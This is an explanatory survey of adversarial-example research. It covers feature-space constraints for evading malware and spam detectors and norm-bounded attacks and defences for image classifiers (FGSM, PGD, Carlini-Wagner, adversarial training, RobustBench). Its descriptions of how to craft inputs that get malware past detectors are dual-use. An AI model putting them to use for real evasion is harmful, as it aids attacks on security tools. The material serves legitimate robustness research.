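# Constraints on adversarial perturbations: norm bounds for images, add-only and bounded features for software

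## What a feature-space constraint says

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine-learning classifier labels it wrongly. Researchers have made such inputs from photographs, spam emails, PDF documents and Android apps. Without limits, an attacker could replace a picture of a dog with a picture of an ostrich, and a classifier that labeled it "ostrich" would be right. Researchers therefore decide in advance which alterations to allow, and express these limits as constraints on the numbers that the classifier receives. For images, the usual constraints keep each pixel within its range and the total change small, so that the picture looks the same. For software, the constraints are meant to keep the program working, most often by letting the attacker add features but not remove them.

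### Classifiers, feature vectors and evasion

A classifier is a function that sorts inputs into classes, such as "malicious" and "benign". Training fits its parameters to labelled examples. The classifier works on a feature vector, a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ) that a separate step, the feature mapping, computes from the photograph or program. In a grey-scale image, each number can be the brightness of one pixel. In a malware detector, each can be a 0 or a 1 that records whether the program calls a certain operating system function (an API call).

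In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) call the set of real objects the problem space and the set of vectors the feature space. A feature-space attack changes the numbers in a vector directly, while a problem-space attack changes the object, and the mapping from objects to vectors then determines the numbers. The difference is slight for raw pixels, because a list of pixel values within range is already an image, but large for software, because changing a vector of 0s and 1s does not produce a program that maps to it.

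Most classifiers reach their decision through a score. A malware detector computes a number g(x) and raises the alarm when g(x) reaches a threshold. Evasion means getting a malicious input below that threshold at test time, when training is over and the attacker can no longer influence the model. (Corrupting the training data is a different attack, known as poisoning.)

A threat model sets out what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Li, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Enhancing Robustness of Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware Samples*, classify attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, a black-box attacker learns only from the model's answers to queries, and gray-box attackers fall in between. Feature-space constraints describe what the attacker can do, so a white-box and a black-box attacker may face the same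 ones.

### The attacker's problem

With these terms the attack becomes an optimisation problem:

maximise L(F(x′), y) over all x′ in A(x)

Here x is the original feature vector, y its true label and F the classifier. L is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the true label. The attacker raises the loss by changing the input, while the parameters, which training adjusts to lower the loss, stay fixed. The allowed set A(x) contains every altered vector x′ that the attacker can produce from x under the threat model.

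For a detector with two classes, raising the loss on a piece of malware amounts to lowering its score. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) put the problem this way in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, which first appeared in 2013. Their attacker minimises the score g(x′) while keeping x′ within a maximum distance of x. They explain that the attacker should push the score as low as possible, even though barely crossing the threshold would count as evasion, because a defender can defeat an input that only just slips through by moving the threshold slightly.

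An attack can also minimize the size of the change instead of working within a fixed budget. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to an image that makes the network give a chosen wrong label, with all pixels still in range. The two versions give much the same information, because if the smallest change that works on some input has size r, a budget is enough to fool the classifier on that input exactly when it is at least r.

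If one allowed set contains another, the highest loss in the larger set is at least as high as in the smaller. Adding constraints or shrinking the budget therefore never helps an attacker who finds the best x′. Readers comparing published results learn little from a success rate unless they know which allowed set was used.

### Four parts of the allowed set

Most allowed sets in the literature combine some or all of four conditions:

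- possible values: lᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every feature i
- permitted direction: x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ for features that the attacker may only raise
- fixed features: x′ᵢ = xᵢ for features that the attacker cannot change
- budget: ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε for the change as a whole

The data format determines which values are possible. On a scale that ends at 255, for example, a pixel cannot have the value 300. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), a paper on attacks against image classifiers, presents this box constraint as the condition that makes the altered input a valid image. The condition for a 0/1 feature is stricter than a pair of limits because the values in between are also impossible. A feature that records whether a program makes an API call cannot be 0.4. The limits l and u are the same for every input, while the other three conditions depend on the attacker's starting input x.

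The direction rule, or add-only constraint, is typical of software. An API call already in a malicious program may be doing the malicious work, so an attacker who deletes it risks breaking the program, while adding a call that does nothing is usually harmless. The attacker cannot safely change some features at all. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) therefore add only features from a list of those that an app can gain without any effect on what it does.

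The budget ε caps the size of the whole change, as measured by the norm ‖·‖. The L1 norm, for instance, adds up the absolute changes of all features, so for 0/1 features it counts how many have flipped. In a related early formulation, *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) gave each feature a weight aᵢ per unit of change and had the attacker look for the successful alteration with the smallest weighted total, Σ aᵢ|x′ᵢ − xᵢ|. A feature with a large enough weight is in effect fixed.

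Limits on a feature's possible values, limits on its direction of change, and the requirement that it stay fixed all apply to one feature at a time, so they can be combined into a single interval per feature. An unrestricted feature can move anywhere in [lᵢ, uᵢ], an add-only feature can move within [xᵢ, uᵢ], and a fixed feature must stay at xᵢ. Pierazzi and colleagues use this form for software, with a lower and an upper bound on each element of the perturbation. Only the budget links the features, because changing one leaves less of the budget for changing the others.

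A small example shows how quickly the conditions shrink the set of allowed vectors. Five 0/1 features give 32 possible vectors. If the starting vector is (1, 0, 0, 1, 0), the add-only constraint fixes the two 1s and leaves 8. Fixing the fifth feature as well leaves 4. A limit of one change then rules out the vector in which both the second and third features become 1, so the attacker can keep the starting vector or change one of those two features.

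These conditions are proxies for what a picture shows or what a program does, since none of them refers to either directly. For images, the main proxy is the budget, which Pierazzi and colleagues say is meant to preserve similarity to the original object. For software, the main proxy for "still works" is the direction rule, backed by the fixed features. Software attacks often have a budget too, but it measures something else. Biggio and colleagues want the distance to reflect the attacker's effort or the cost of the manipulation. In their spam example, it limits how many words the spammer can alter before the message loses its meaning.

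How well the stand-ins work has to be tested, and researchers have been fairly open that some are conveniences. Li and colleagues call the insertion-only rule a simplifying assumption, since attackers can also delete and replace parts of a program. The four conditions also leave some constraints out. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) traces constraints to two origins, the nature of the domain and how engineers built the features. The second can make features depend on each other. If a detector counts short sequences of API calls, inserting one call changes several counts together, and rules about single features can't express that.

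### Digits and PDF files under one formulation

Biggio and colleagues ran the same gradient descent attack on images and on malware, changing little except the allowed set. Each step moves the vector a short way in the direction in which the score falls fastest. If the vector leaves the allowed set, the attack moves it back to the boundary, which is called projection.

| | Handwritten digits | PDF malware |
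|---|---|---|
| Features | brightness of 784 pixels | counts of about 100 keywords |
| Possible values | 0 to 1 (grey levels 0 to 255, rescaled) | at most 100 per keyword |
| Direction | up or down | up only |
| Fixed features | none | none |
| Budget (L1 norm) | 5000 grey levels in total | 0 to 50 added keywords |

The digits came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals in images of 28 × 28 pixels. The target was a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that adds up weighted feature values, trained on 100 examples to tell a "3" from a "7". The attack could change the image by a total of 5000 grey levels, enough to turn about 20 of the 784 pixels from black to white or to shift every pixel by about 6 levels. Each step used 10 levels, so the attack reached the limit in 500 steps. *AdversariaLib* (2016), a software library that reproduces the demonstration, shows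 the altered digit when the classifier first misclassifies the 3 as a 7 and again after further steps.

At the end of the run, the image only weakly resembled a 7, yet the classifier reliably classified it as one. Biggio and colleagues then repeated the attack with an extra "mimicry" term in the objective, which rewards vectors close to known examples of the target class. This time the result looked like a mixture of a 3 and a 7. The allowed set was the same in both runs, so the budget limited how much the image could change but did not by itself guarantee that the image kept its meaning.

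For the PDF files, the features were counts of the keywords that mark the objects inside a document. Removing an embedded object often corrupts the file, but the format makes it easy to add new ones. Biggio and colleagues therefore required x ≤ x′, which makes a lower limit on the counts unnecessary. They set the upper limit at 100 per keyword because this was near the 95th percentile of each feature and reduced the influence of unusual files. This limit describes the detector's input more than PDFs themselves, which can contain a keyword more than 100 times.

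The researchers randomly split 500 malicious and 500 benign files into training and test halves five times. They set the detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.5% of benign files, and recorded the share of malicious files it missed as the budget rose from 0 to 50 added keywords. Adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade the linear SVM.

This is because the score is linear, so adding one occurrence of keyword i changes it by the weight wᵢ, whatever else the file contains. The best attack therefore adds the keyword with the most negative weight, the one most typical of benign files, until its count reaches the cap, then moves to the next. The direction rule prevents the attacker from removing keywords with positive weights, which would also lower the score. The cap determines when the attacker must switch keywords, and the budget sets the number of additions. If a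 file's score were 3 above the threshold and the most useful keyword had a weight of −0.5, six additions would bring the score to the threshold and a seventh would bring it below.

An SVM with a curved decision boundary (an RBF kernel) was somewhat more robust than the linear one. Neural networks at first seemed much more robust, but Biggio and colleagues attributed this to the limits of the attack's search. Far from the decision boundary, the network's score is nearly flat, so gradient descent stops after a few steps. When they added the mimicry term, evasion of the neural networks rose markedly under the same constraints, though the term made the attack on the linear SVM less efficient. An evasion curve of this kind therefore gives a lower bound on the evasion the constraints allow, because a better search may find an evading vector that a weaker one missed.

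Biggio and colleagues also tested an attacker with partial knowledge, who trained a substitute detector on 100 files labelled by the real one. Without mimicry, this attack succeeded only slightly less often than the white-box version. A later survey, *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), credits the study with the first evidence that non-linear malware detectors can be evaded, contradicting an earlier report. Biggio and colleagues considered it straightforward to turn their altered keyword counts back into real PDFs, but warned that this is not so for more complex features.

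### From spam filters to neural malware detectors

Add-only attacks are older than the term "adversarial example". In 2005, Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* studied spammers who add words typical of legitimate email to a message and leave the sales pitch unchanged. Lowd and Meek attacked two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, both of which sum a weight for each word, much as the linear SVM does for keywords. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, but adding well-chosen words worked. Without any feedback from the filter, 112 added words would get half of the blocked spam past the first filter, and 149 would do the same for the second. An attacker who could send test messages needed only 29 words for the first filter and 9 for the second with more than 60,000 queries, or 59 and 20 with a few thousand. Retraining the filters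 on padded messages restored their accuracy and was the only remedy Lowd and Meek found effective.

The field was already established when researchers began attacking deep networks. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of its first ten years, cites a 2007 workshop on machine learning in adversarial settings. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" and shifted attention to images. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the human eye could not tell their altered pictures from the originals, according to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). In 2016 Grosse and colleagues applied the method to neural networks that detect Android malware. They required the software's behaviour, rather than its appearance, to stay unchanged, and allowed at most 20 added features. Current work still takes this approach. In *More Is Never Less* (2026), Herzog,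 McFadden and Cavallaro begin their account of attacks on malware detectors with Lowd and Meek's good words, and the attackers in their own tests may only add features.

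## Pixel ranges and norm bounds in image attacks

Attacks on images usually need only two of the four conditions, the box constraint and the budget. The direction rule and the fixed features don't apply because an attacker can make any pixel brighter or darker. How much the attacker can change an image within a given budget depends on the norm used to measure the change.

### Four norms

Write δ = x′ − x for the perturbation. For p ≥ 1, its Lp norm is

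‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Image attacks use four measures from this family:

- L1 adds up the absolute changes, Σ|δᵢ|.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, √(Σδᵢ²).
- L∞ is the largest change to any single value, max|δᵢ|, which the formula approaches as p grows.
- L0 counts the values that differ. It is not a true norm, because doubling a perturbation leaves the count the same.

Colour images need a convention for L0, since each pixel has three values (red, green and blue). Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, count a pixel once however many of its colours change, while an older L0 attack counts each changed colour separately. The two counts for the same perturbation can therefore differ by a factor of up to three.

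When every value in the image moves up or down by the full ε that an L∞ bound allows, the result is a faint grain over the whole picture. An L0 bound lets a few pixels change to any colour while the rest stay untouched, so the result can be a handful of bright specks. Under L1, moving one value by 100 levels counts the same as moving 100 values by one level, and attacks tend to concentrate on few pixels. L2 squares each change before adding, so one large change adds far more than many small changes with the same total.

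The usual test images come from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each has 32 × 32 pixels and three colours, or 3,072 values, which researchers scale from 0–255 to 0–1. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, give the customary budgets for the three true norms. Converted back to brightness levels, and provided the pixel range leaves room, they allow the following changes:

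| Norm | Usual ε (0–1 scale) | Concentrated on as few values as possible | Spread evenly over all 3,072 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 8/255 | 8 levels on one value | 8 levels each |
| L2 | 0.5 | 127.5 levels on one value | 2.3 levels each |
| L1 | 12 | 255 levels on each of 12 values | 1 level each |

A bound in one norm implies a bound in another, though often a loose one. If all n values change by ε, the L2 norm of the perturbation is √(n · ε²) = ε√n. For a CIFAR-10 image and an L∞ bound of 8/255, that gives 0.0314 × 55.4 ≈ 1.74, about three and a half times the usual L2 bound. The factor √n grows with image size, so at 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers, an L∞ bound of only 4/255 permits an L2 change of about 6.1.

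The two usual allowed sets overlap, but neither contains the other. An attacker can shift the whole image by 8 levels under the L∞ budget but not the L2 budget, and can change one value by 127 levels under the L2 budget but not the L∞ budget.

### The pixel range and whole numbers

The box constraint trims the L∞ intervals of pixels near black or white. On the 0–255 scale, perturbed value i may lie between max(0, xᵢ − ε) and min(255, xᵢ + ε). With ε = 8, a pixel of 250 may move within 242–255, since 255 is the maximum value. A pixel of 128 keeps its full interval of 120–136, and a pixel of 3 may move within 0–11.

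Image files also store brightness as whole numbers, while most attacks treat it as continuous. Carlini and Wagner solve the continuous problem first and then round each value to the nearest level. If rounding spoils the attack, they search among whole-number images by changing one pixel value at a time, which never failed in their tests. Rounding has little effect on an attack that shifts pixels by 10% of the range, but it can undo the much smaller changes their attack makes. In an extreme case, they made an ImageNet classifier err by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

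Under an L∞ bound of a whole number of levels, rounding cannot take the image out of the allowed set, because both ends of every interval are whole numbers. Rounding can, however, make a perturbation exceed an L2 bound. If every value has changed by 0.6 of a level, rounding turns each change into a full level and increases the perturbation's L2 norm by two-thirds.

### The fast gradient sign method

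The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, carries out the whole attack in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(F(x), y))

The attacker computes the gradient ∇ₓL, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value increases. Using only the signs of these rates, the attacker raises every value with a positive gradient by ε, lowers every value with a negative one by ε, and clips the result to the pixel range. To move the classifier towards a chosen wrong label t, the attacker instead computes the loss for t and subtracts the step.

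The signs of the gradient are enough because the L∞ bound limits each value separately. Close to x, the loss changes by approximately Σwᵢδᵢ, where wᵢ is the gradient for value i, so the attacker's best choice for each δᵢ is the full ε with the sign of wᵢ, however small wᵢ is. Under L2, a larger change to one value leaves less room to change the others, and the best step is proportional to the gradient, δ = ε · w/‖w‖₂. Under L1, the best step changes only the value whose gradient is largest in magnitude, by the full ε.

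For the same pixels, 250, 128 and 3, with gradients 0.9, −0.2 and 0.4 and a budget of 8 levels in each norm, the L∞ step is (+8, −8, +8), which clipping reduces to (+5, −8, +8). The L2 step is roughly (+7.2, −1.6, +3.2) before clipping. The L1 step is (+8, 0, 0), but the first pixel can rise by only 5 levels, so clipping would remove the other 3.

Croce and Hein derive the best L1 step for an attacker who takes the box into account. The step changes the value with the largest gradient as far as the box allows, then the value with the next largest, and so on until the budget runs out. In the example this gives (+5, 0, +3). They show that the box spreads the best L1 step over more values than the norm bound alone would. If the pixel values are random, the step changes more than 2ε of them on average, which is more than 24 for the usual budget of ε = 12.

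FGSM is fast because it needs only one gradient, but the approximation Σwᵢδᵢ holds only near x. After a step of 8 levels in every value, the gradient may point in a different direction. Carlini and Wagner point out that its designers aimed for speed rather than the smallest perturbation.

### Projected gradient descent

Kurakin and colleagues refined FGSM by taking several smaller steps and clipping after each one, and found better adversarial examples this way. The general version is projected gradient descent (PGD), the same scheme that Biggio and colleagues used on handwritten digits:

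1. Start at x, or at a random point in the allowed set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Take a step of size η in the best direction for the chosen norm, which for L∞ means the signs of the gradient.
4. Project the result onto the allowed set.
5. Repeat from step 2, and keep the image with the highest loss.

Attackers raise the loss, so "ascent" would be the more accurate word, but the name has stuck.

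With ε = 8 and steps of 2 levels, a pixel of 128 needs four steps in one direction to reach its limit of 136. A pixel of 250 would reach 256 after three steps, so projection returns it to 255. If the gradient at that pixel later changes sign, the attack can lower it again, whereas FGSM sets the direction once at the start.

### When clipping is an exact projection

Projecting a vector u means finding the allowed vector z that minimises Σ(uᵢ − zᵢ)². With an L∞ bound and a box, each value has its own interval, so each term of the sum can be minimised separately. Clipping does this by keeping uᵢ if it lies in its interval and otherwise replacing it with the nearer endpoint, so it is an exact projection.

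An L2 bound constrains all the pixel values jointly. Rescaling a perturbation longer than ε to length ε is an exact projection onto the L2 bound, and clipping the image is an exact projection onto the pixel range. However, doing one after the other does not generally give the nearest point that satisfies both constraints.

For example, suppose an attack on the two-pixel image x = (250, 128) has an L2 budget of 8 levels, and a step has changed the pixels by (12, 9), to u = (262, 137).

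| Method | Change from x | Length of the change | Distance from u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale, then clip | (5, 4.8) | 6.9 | 8.2 |
| Clip, then rescale | (3.9, 7.0) | 8.0 | 8.4 |
| Exact projection | (5, 6.2) | 8.0 | 7.5 |

Rescaling first gives (6.4, 4.8). Clipping then reduces the first change to 5 and leaves part of the budget unused. The exact projection also stops the first pixel at 255, but it lets the second use the remaining budget and change by up to √(64 − 25) ≈ 6.2. Both shortcuts produce a point in the allowed set, so repeating them changes nothing.

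The same fault measurably weakens L1 attacks. Earlier attacks projected onto the L1 bound and then clipped to the pixel range. Croce and Hein prove that the resulting image is never farther from x, in L1 distance, than the exact projection, and is strictly closer under fairly weak conditions, so these attacks cannot reach part of the allowed set. Their exact method shrinks every change by the same amount λ, stopping at zero, and caps each change at the room left in the pixel range. It chooses λ so that the total size of the changes equals ε. This takes about as long as projecting onto the L1 bound alone. In tests on two CIFAR-10 networks, exact projection made almost every attack stronger. Croce and Hein expect the pixel range to matter most for L1, because the usual L1 budget of 12 is far larger than the budgets for L2 and L∞.

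### Carlini and Wagner's change of variables

Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen label t, so their attack has no fixed budget. Their L2 version minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′)

The function f measures how far the classifier is from choosing t. It uses the logits Z, the raw scores that a network computes before converting them to probabilities:

f(x′) = max(max over i ≠ t of Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ)

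With κ = 0, f is positive while some other label has a higher score than t, and falls to zero once t's score equals the highest of the others. A larger κ makes the attack continue until t's score exceeds every other score by at least κ.

The constant c balances the two terms. If c is too small, the attack stays near x and fails, while a c that is too large lets it succeed but changes the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest c that works. When comparing settings, they used 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 optimisation steps in each.

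The box constraint remains. Clipping after every step can confuse optimisers with momentum, which carry over part of the previous step and do not expect the image to move underneath them. Clipping inside the objective instead creates flat spots: once a value has gone far beyond the limit, small changes have no effect on the result, the gradient is zero, and the attack cannot find its way back. Carlini and Wagner avoid both problems by expressing each pixel through a new variable wᵢ:

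x′ᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so x′ᵢ lies between 0 and 1 for every wᵢ. The optimiser can therefore change w freely and the image stays in range. A pixel of 250 corresponds to w ≈ 1.96. Raising w to 3 brings the pixel to about 254.4, and any further increase only moves it closer to 255.

In practice the choice made less difference than this reasoning suggests. In 1,000 MNIST attacks with a good objective function and randomly chosen targets, the average L2 distortion was 3.47 with the change of variables, 3.41 with clipping after each step, and 4.11 with clipping inside the objective. All three methods always succeeded. The choice of objective function mattered more, as the best and worst differed by a factor of three.

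L0 counts the changed pixels, so it changes only in whole-number steps and has no useful gradient. The L0 version therefore runs the L2 attack repeatedly. After each run, it restores the pixels that contributed least and excludes them from further changes, until the attack can no longer succeed with fewer pixels.

Carlini and Wagner's attacks broke defensive distillation, a prominent defence that trains a second network on the soft outputs of a first. Distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attacks succeeded on 100% of images against distilled networks under the L0, L2 and L∞ norms. The defence failed even under the norm for which its designers had first claimed security, so the 0.5% rate reflected the weakness of the earlier attacks.

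### Adversarial training

The defence that has held up best puts the attack inside the training loop. Madry and colleagues stated its objective in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018):

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in A(x) of L(F_θ(x′), y) ]

Here θ denotes the classifier's parameters, and the average is taken over the labelled training examples. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem from the previous section. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, except that the classifier learns from the worst allowed version of each image.

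Each training step first uses PGD, with θ fixed, to search for a perturbed image with a high loss, then adjusts θ to lower the loss on that image. Old perturbations stop working as the classifier changes, so the search restarts for every batch of images. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, a 2024 conference paper, identifies these repeated attacks as the reason the method is hard to scale up. With three PGD steps, every update takes about four gradient computations instead of one.

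Researchers therefore tend to train with an attack that takes little compute and test with one that takes more. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses ImageNet classifiers trained against three-step PGD. It reports their accuracy under 100-step PGD and AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks, both with an L∞ bound of 4/255.

PGD only approximates the inner maximum, and a classifier can learn to resist PGD's perturbations without resisting others within the same bound. Croce and Hein found that training with standard PGD failed in this way under an L1 bound of ε = 12. One explanation they offer is that the network adapted to the particular sparsity of PGD's perturbations and remained vulnerable to perturbations with different sparsity. Training with their own L1 attack, which varies the number of values it changes, produced the most L1-robust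 classifier published up to then.

### Standard budgets and current results

The usual values of ε are conventions. Madry and colleagues allowed each pixel value to change by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and most later work kept that limit, although seven models on the main leaderboard use 0.031, or about 7.9/255. Croce and Hein took the L1 limit of 12 from 2020 work by Maini and colleagues, and they describe 0.5 as the standard for L2. The usual L∞ limit for ImageNet is 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 limit. The original, informal requirement for FGSM was that ε be small enough for nobody to notice the change, but a small norm does not by itself show that the content is the same.

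Fixed budgets make a ranking possible. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, rank published defences by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model labels correctly even after attack. They exclude defences with random components, with zero gradients, or with an optimisation loop inside the classifier, because such features often obstruct gradient-based attacks without making the model more robust. On 22 May 2026 the best listed results were:

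| Dataset | Norm and ε | Best robust accuracy | Same model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 84.97% | 95.54% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 59.68% | 78.62% |

An ordinarily trained network scores 0% in all three settings. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for L∞, the model by Madry and colleagues scores 44.04%. The top model, from 2024, scores nearly 30 points higher and was trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images.

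A better attack can only lower these figures. On the RobustBench leaderboard of 2 April 2026, AutoAttack alone would put a model called MeanSparse first, at 75.28%, but a stronger attack reduced it to 73.10% and second place. In a demonstration by Croce and colleagues on 50 images, one robust model kept 58% accuracy against PGD but 52% against two of the four attacks in AutoAttack.

Robust models also make more mistakes on unaltered images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the models on RobustBench with ordinarily trained ones. With exactly matched architectures, the robust CIFAR-10 models were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate under the L∞ setting and 4.0 points less accurate under the L2 setting. On ImageNet the gap was 8.5 points. Bunzel attributes the smaller L2 gap to the weaker threat that a budget of 0.5 represents. The 84.97% and 73.71% in the table are likewise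 measured against different threats, so they do not show that L2 attacks are easier to resist in general.

### Robustness under one norm and under several

A classifier can withstand every perturbation in one allowed set and fail against one in another. Suppose its decision on an image depends on a single value, which must move 20 levels to change the label. No attack with an L∞ bound of 8 levels can succeed, but an L2 budget of 0.5 allows that value to move by 127 levels. The reverse happens if the decision depends equally on all 3,072 values and changes once each has moved 5 levels in the right direction. This perturbation has an L2 norm of about 1.09, which exceeds the L2 budget, but it is within the L∞ bound.

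Rice and colleagues trained a network for L2 robustness that has 67.68% robust accuracy on RobustBench's L2 list at ε = 0.5. Croce and Hein used an L2-trained network from the same work to test their L1 attacks with a budget of 12. That budget allows twelve values to go from black to white, an L2 change of √12 ≈ 3.5, which is seven times the limit in the L2 ranking. The 67.68% score does not measure robustness to such images, so the network needs a separate test under L1.

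Robust image classifiers can be less accurate than ordinary ones on artificial fog, a change that falls outside the usual norm bounds. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 classifiers on 1,000 heavily fogged images. The ordinarily trained one labelled 74.4% correctly, while three trained for L∞ robustness managed 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Fog is an unfavourable case, since adversarial training improves average accuracy across the full collection of corruptions that includes it. Accuracy on that collection also depends on the norm used in training. Of two robust networks with the same architecture from one 2021 paper, the one trained for L2 reached 88.23% and the one trained for L∞ 82.82%, against 73.46% for an ordinary network.

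One response is to train under a single norm and test robustness under others. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) trained classifiers against L∞ attacks, then tested them against L1 and L2 attacks as well. Replacing the first layer, which cuts the image into patches, with a small stack of convolutions improved robustness to L∞ attacks and improved robustness to L1 and L2 attacks even more.

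The min-max objective can also cover several norms directly. The allowed set A(x) becomes the union of the L1, L2 and L∞ sets, and training uses whichever attack produces the highest loss, which requires running one attack per norm. An image then counts as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly under every attack. If a classifier has 70% robust accuracy under one norm and 80% under another, its accuracy against an attacker who can choose either norm is at most 70% and could be as low as 50%, depending on how many images fail under both.

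## How well norm bounds keep an image's meaning

Robust accuracy is only meaningful if every image inside the norm bound still shows what the original showed. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) distinguish two ways a norm bound can fail to capture similarity. A small norm may be unnecessary for similarity, because some images look alike even when the distance between them is large, and an evaluation limited to the bound misses these. It may also be insufficient, because some images inside the bound show something else, and the evaluation then counts a classifier's correct answer as an error.

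### Large distances between similar images

Norms compare each pixel only with the pixel in the same position in the original image. If an image consists of alternating black and white columns, each one pixel wide, shifting it sideways by one pixel swaps black and white at every pixel. The L0 and L∞ distances then reach their maximum, though a viewer would hardly notice the shift.

The effect is smaller for photographs but still large. Sharif and colleagues measured two CIFAR-10 pictures that other researchers had slightly rotated and shifted, which made a network mistake a dog for a cat and a horse for a truck. In each picture, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed. The L2 distance was at least 15.83 and the L∞ distance at least 0.87, both around thirty times the usual limits. Brightening a whole CIFAR-10 picture by 20 levels also gives a large L2 distance of about 4.3, more than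 eight times the usual limit.

Robustness inside a norm bound does not always carry over to larger changes that keep an image's meaning. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) attacked the robust digit classifier of Madry and colleagues by altering only background pixels more than two steps away from the digit. The digits stayed legible, but the classifier's accuracy fell to zero. A simpler attack, which required no knowledge of the network, drew a line at a random angle across the image. The median number of tries before an error was six.

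### What people saw inside the bound

To test whether a small norm is enough to ensure that an altered picture looks like the original, Sharif and colleagues asked 399 people in the United States to label 25 small pictures each, choosing from ten labels. One group saw unaltered pictures, another saw pictures altered to fool a neural network, and a third saw pictures altered by a similar amount to fool people as well. Each person saw only one version of a picture, so nobody could compare versions. If the groups disagreed about the content, the researchers concluded that the versions did not look alike.

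For the L0 study, a member of the team edited 75 digits by hand, changing an average of 4.48% of the pixels, or about 35 of 784. For L2 and L∞, the researchers used gradient attacks guided by the structural similarity index (SSIM), a measure of perceived image quality on which identical pictures score 1. They raised SSIM for the second group's pictures and lowered it for the third group's, at the same norm bound.

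| Norm and images | Size of the change | Accuracy on unaltered images | Altered to fool the network only | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, digits | 4–5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, photographs | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, photographs | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The evidence is strongest for L0. People who saw the hand-edited digits rated their confidence at 4.19 out of 5, and the majority vote matched the original digit for none of the 75 images. With the photographs, confidence fell to about 3 in the third group, so some participants may have been guessing at a degraded picture rather than seeing a different object.

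The distances allowed for photographs were also large. An L2 distance of 6 is twelve times the usual CIFAR-10 limit, and an L∞ distance of 0.1 is about three times the usual one. Sharif and colleagues chose the L2 limit themselves because they found no published limit for what people fail to notice. They accept that it may be impossible to fool people within smaller bounds, so the study does not show whether an attacker can change what people see within the usual limits. It does show that distance alone does not determine whether an image keeps its meaning, since people's accuracy at the same L2 distance was 89% or 57% depending on which pixels changed and how.

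### Changing the digit without changing the answer

An invariance-based adversarial example changes an image's content without changing the classifier's answer. This is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example, which exploits the classifier's excessive sensitivity to changes that leave the content intact. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed that they could alter the class content of almost any MNIST or ImageNet image without changing a network's hidden activations, the numbers it computes before reaching an answer. They set no limit on the size of the change.

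Two later papers with overlapping authors added the limit. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, and Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, searched for such images near MNIST digits. Their L0 method works as follows:

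1. Take a test digit, such as an 8, and collect the training images of all other digits.
2. Rotate, shift, shear and resize those images slightly, and keep the version closest to the 8, for instance a 3.
3. Mark the pixels where the two images differ by more than half the brightness range, and group them into clusters.
4. Copy different combinations of clusters onto the 8, and use an image-generating network to judge which result looks most like a real digit.

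The clustering and selection halve the number of changed pixels, to an average of 25.9 in successful examples. The simpler L∞ method moves every pixel as far towards the other image as the bound allows. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the bound. None of these methods uses the classifier under attack, so the same images can be used to test any model.

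Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unmodified. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a label other than the original one. Tramèr and colleagues report these success rates:

| Norm and budget (0–1 scale) | Automated attack | Edited by hand |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 55% | not reported |
| L∞, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L∞, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

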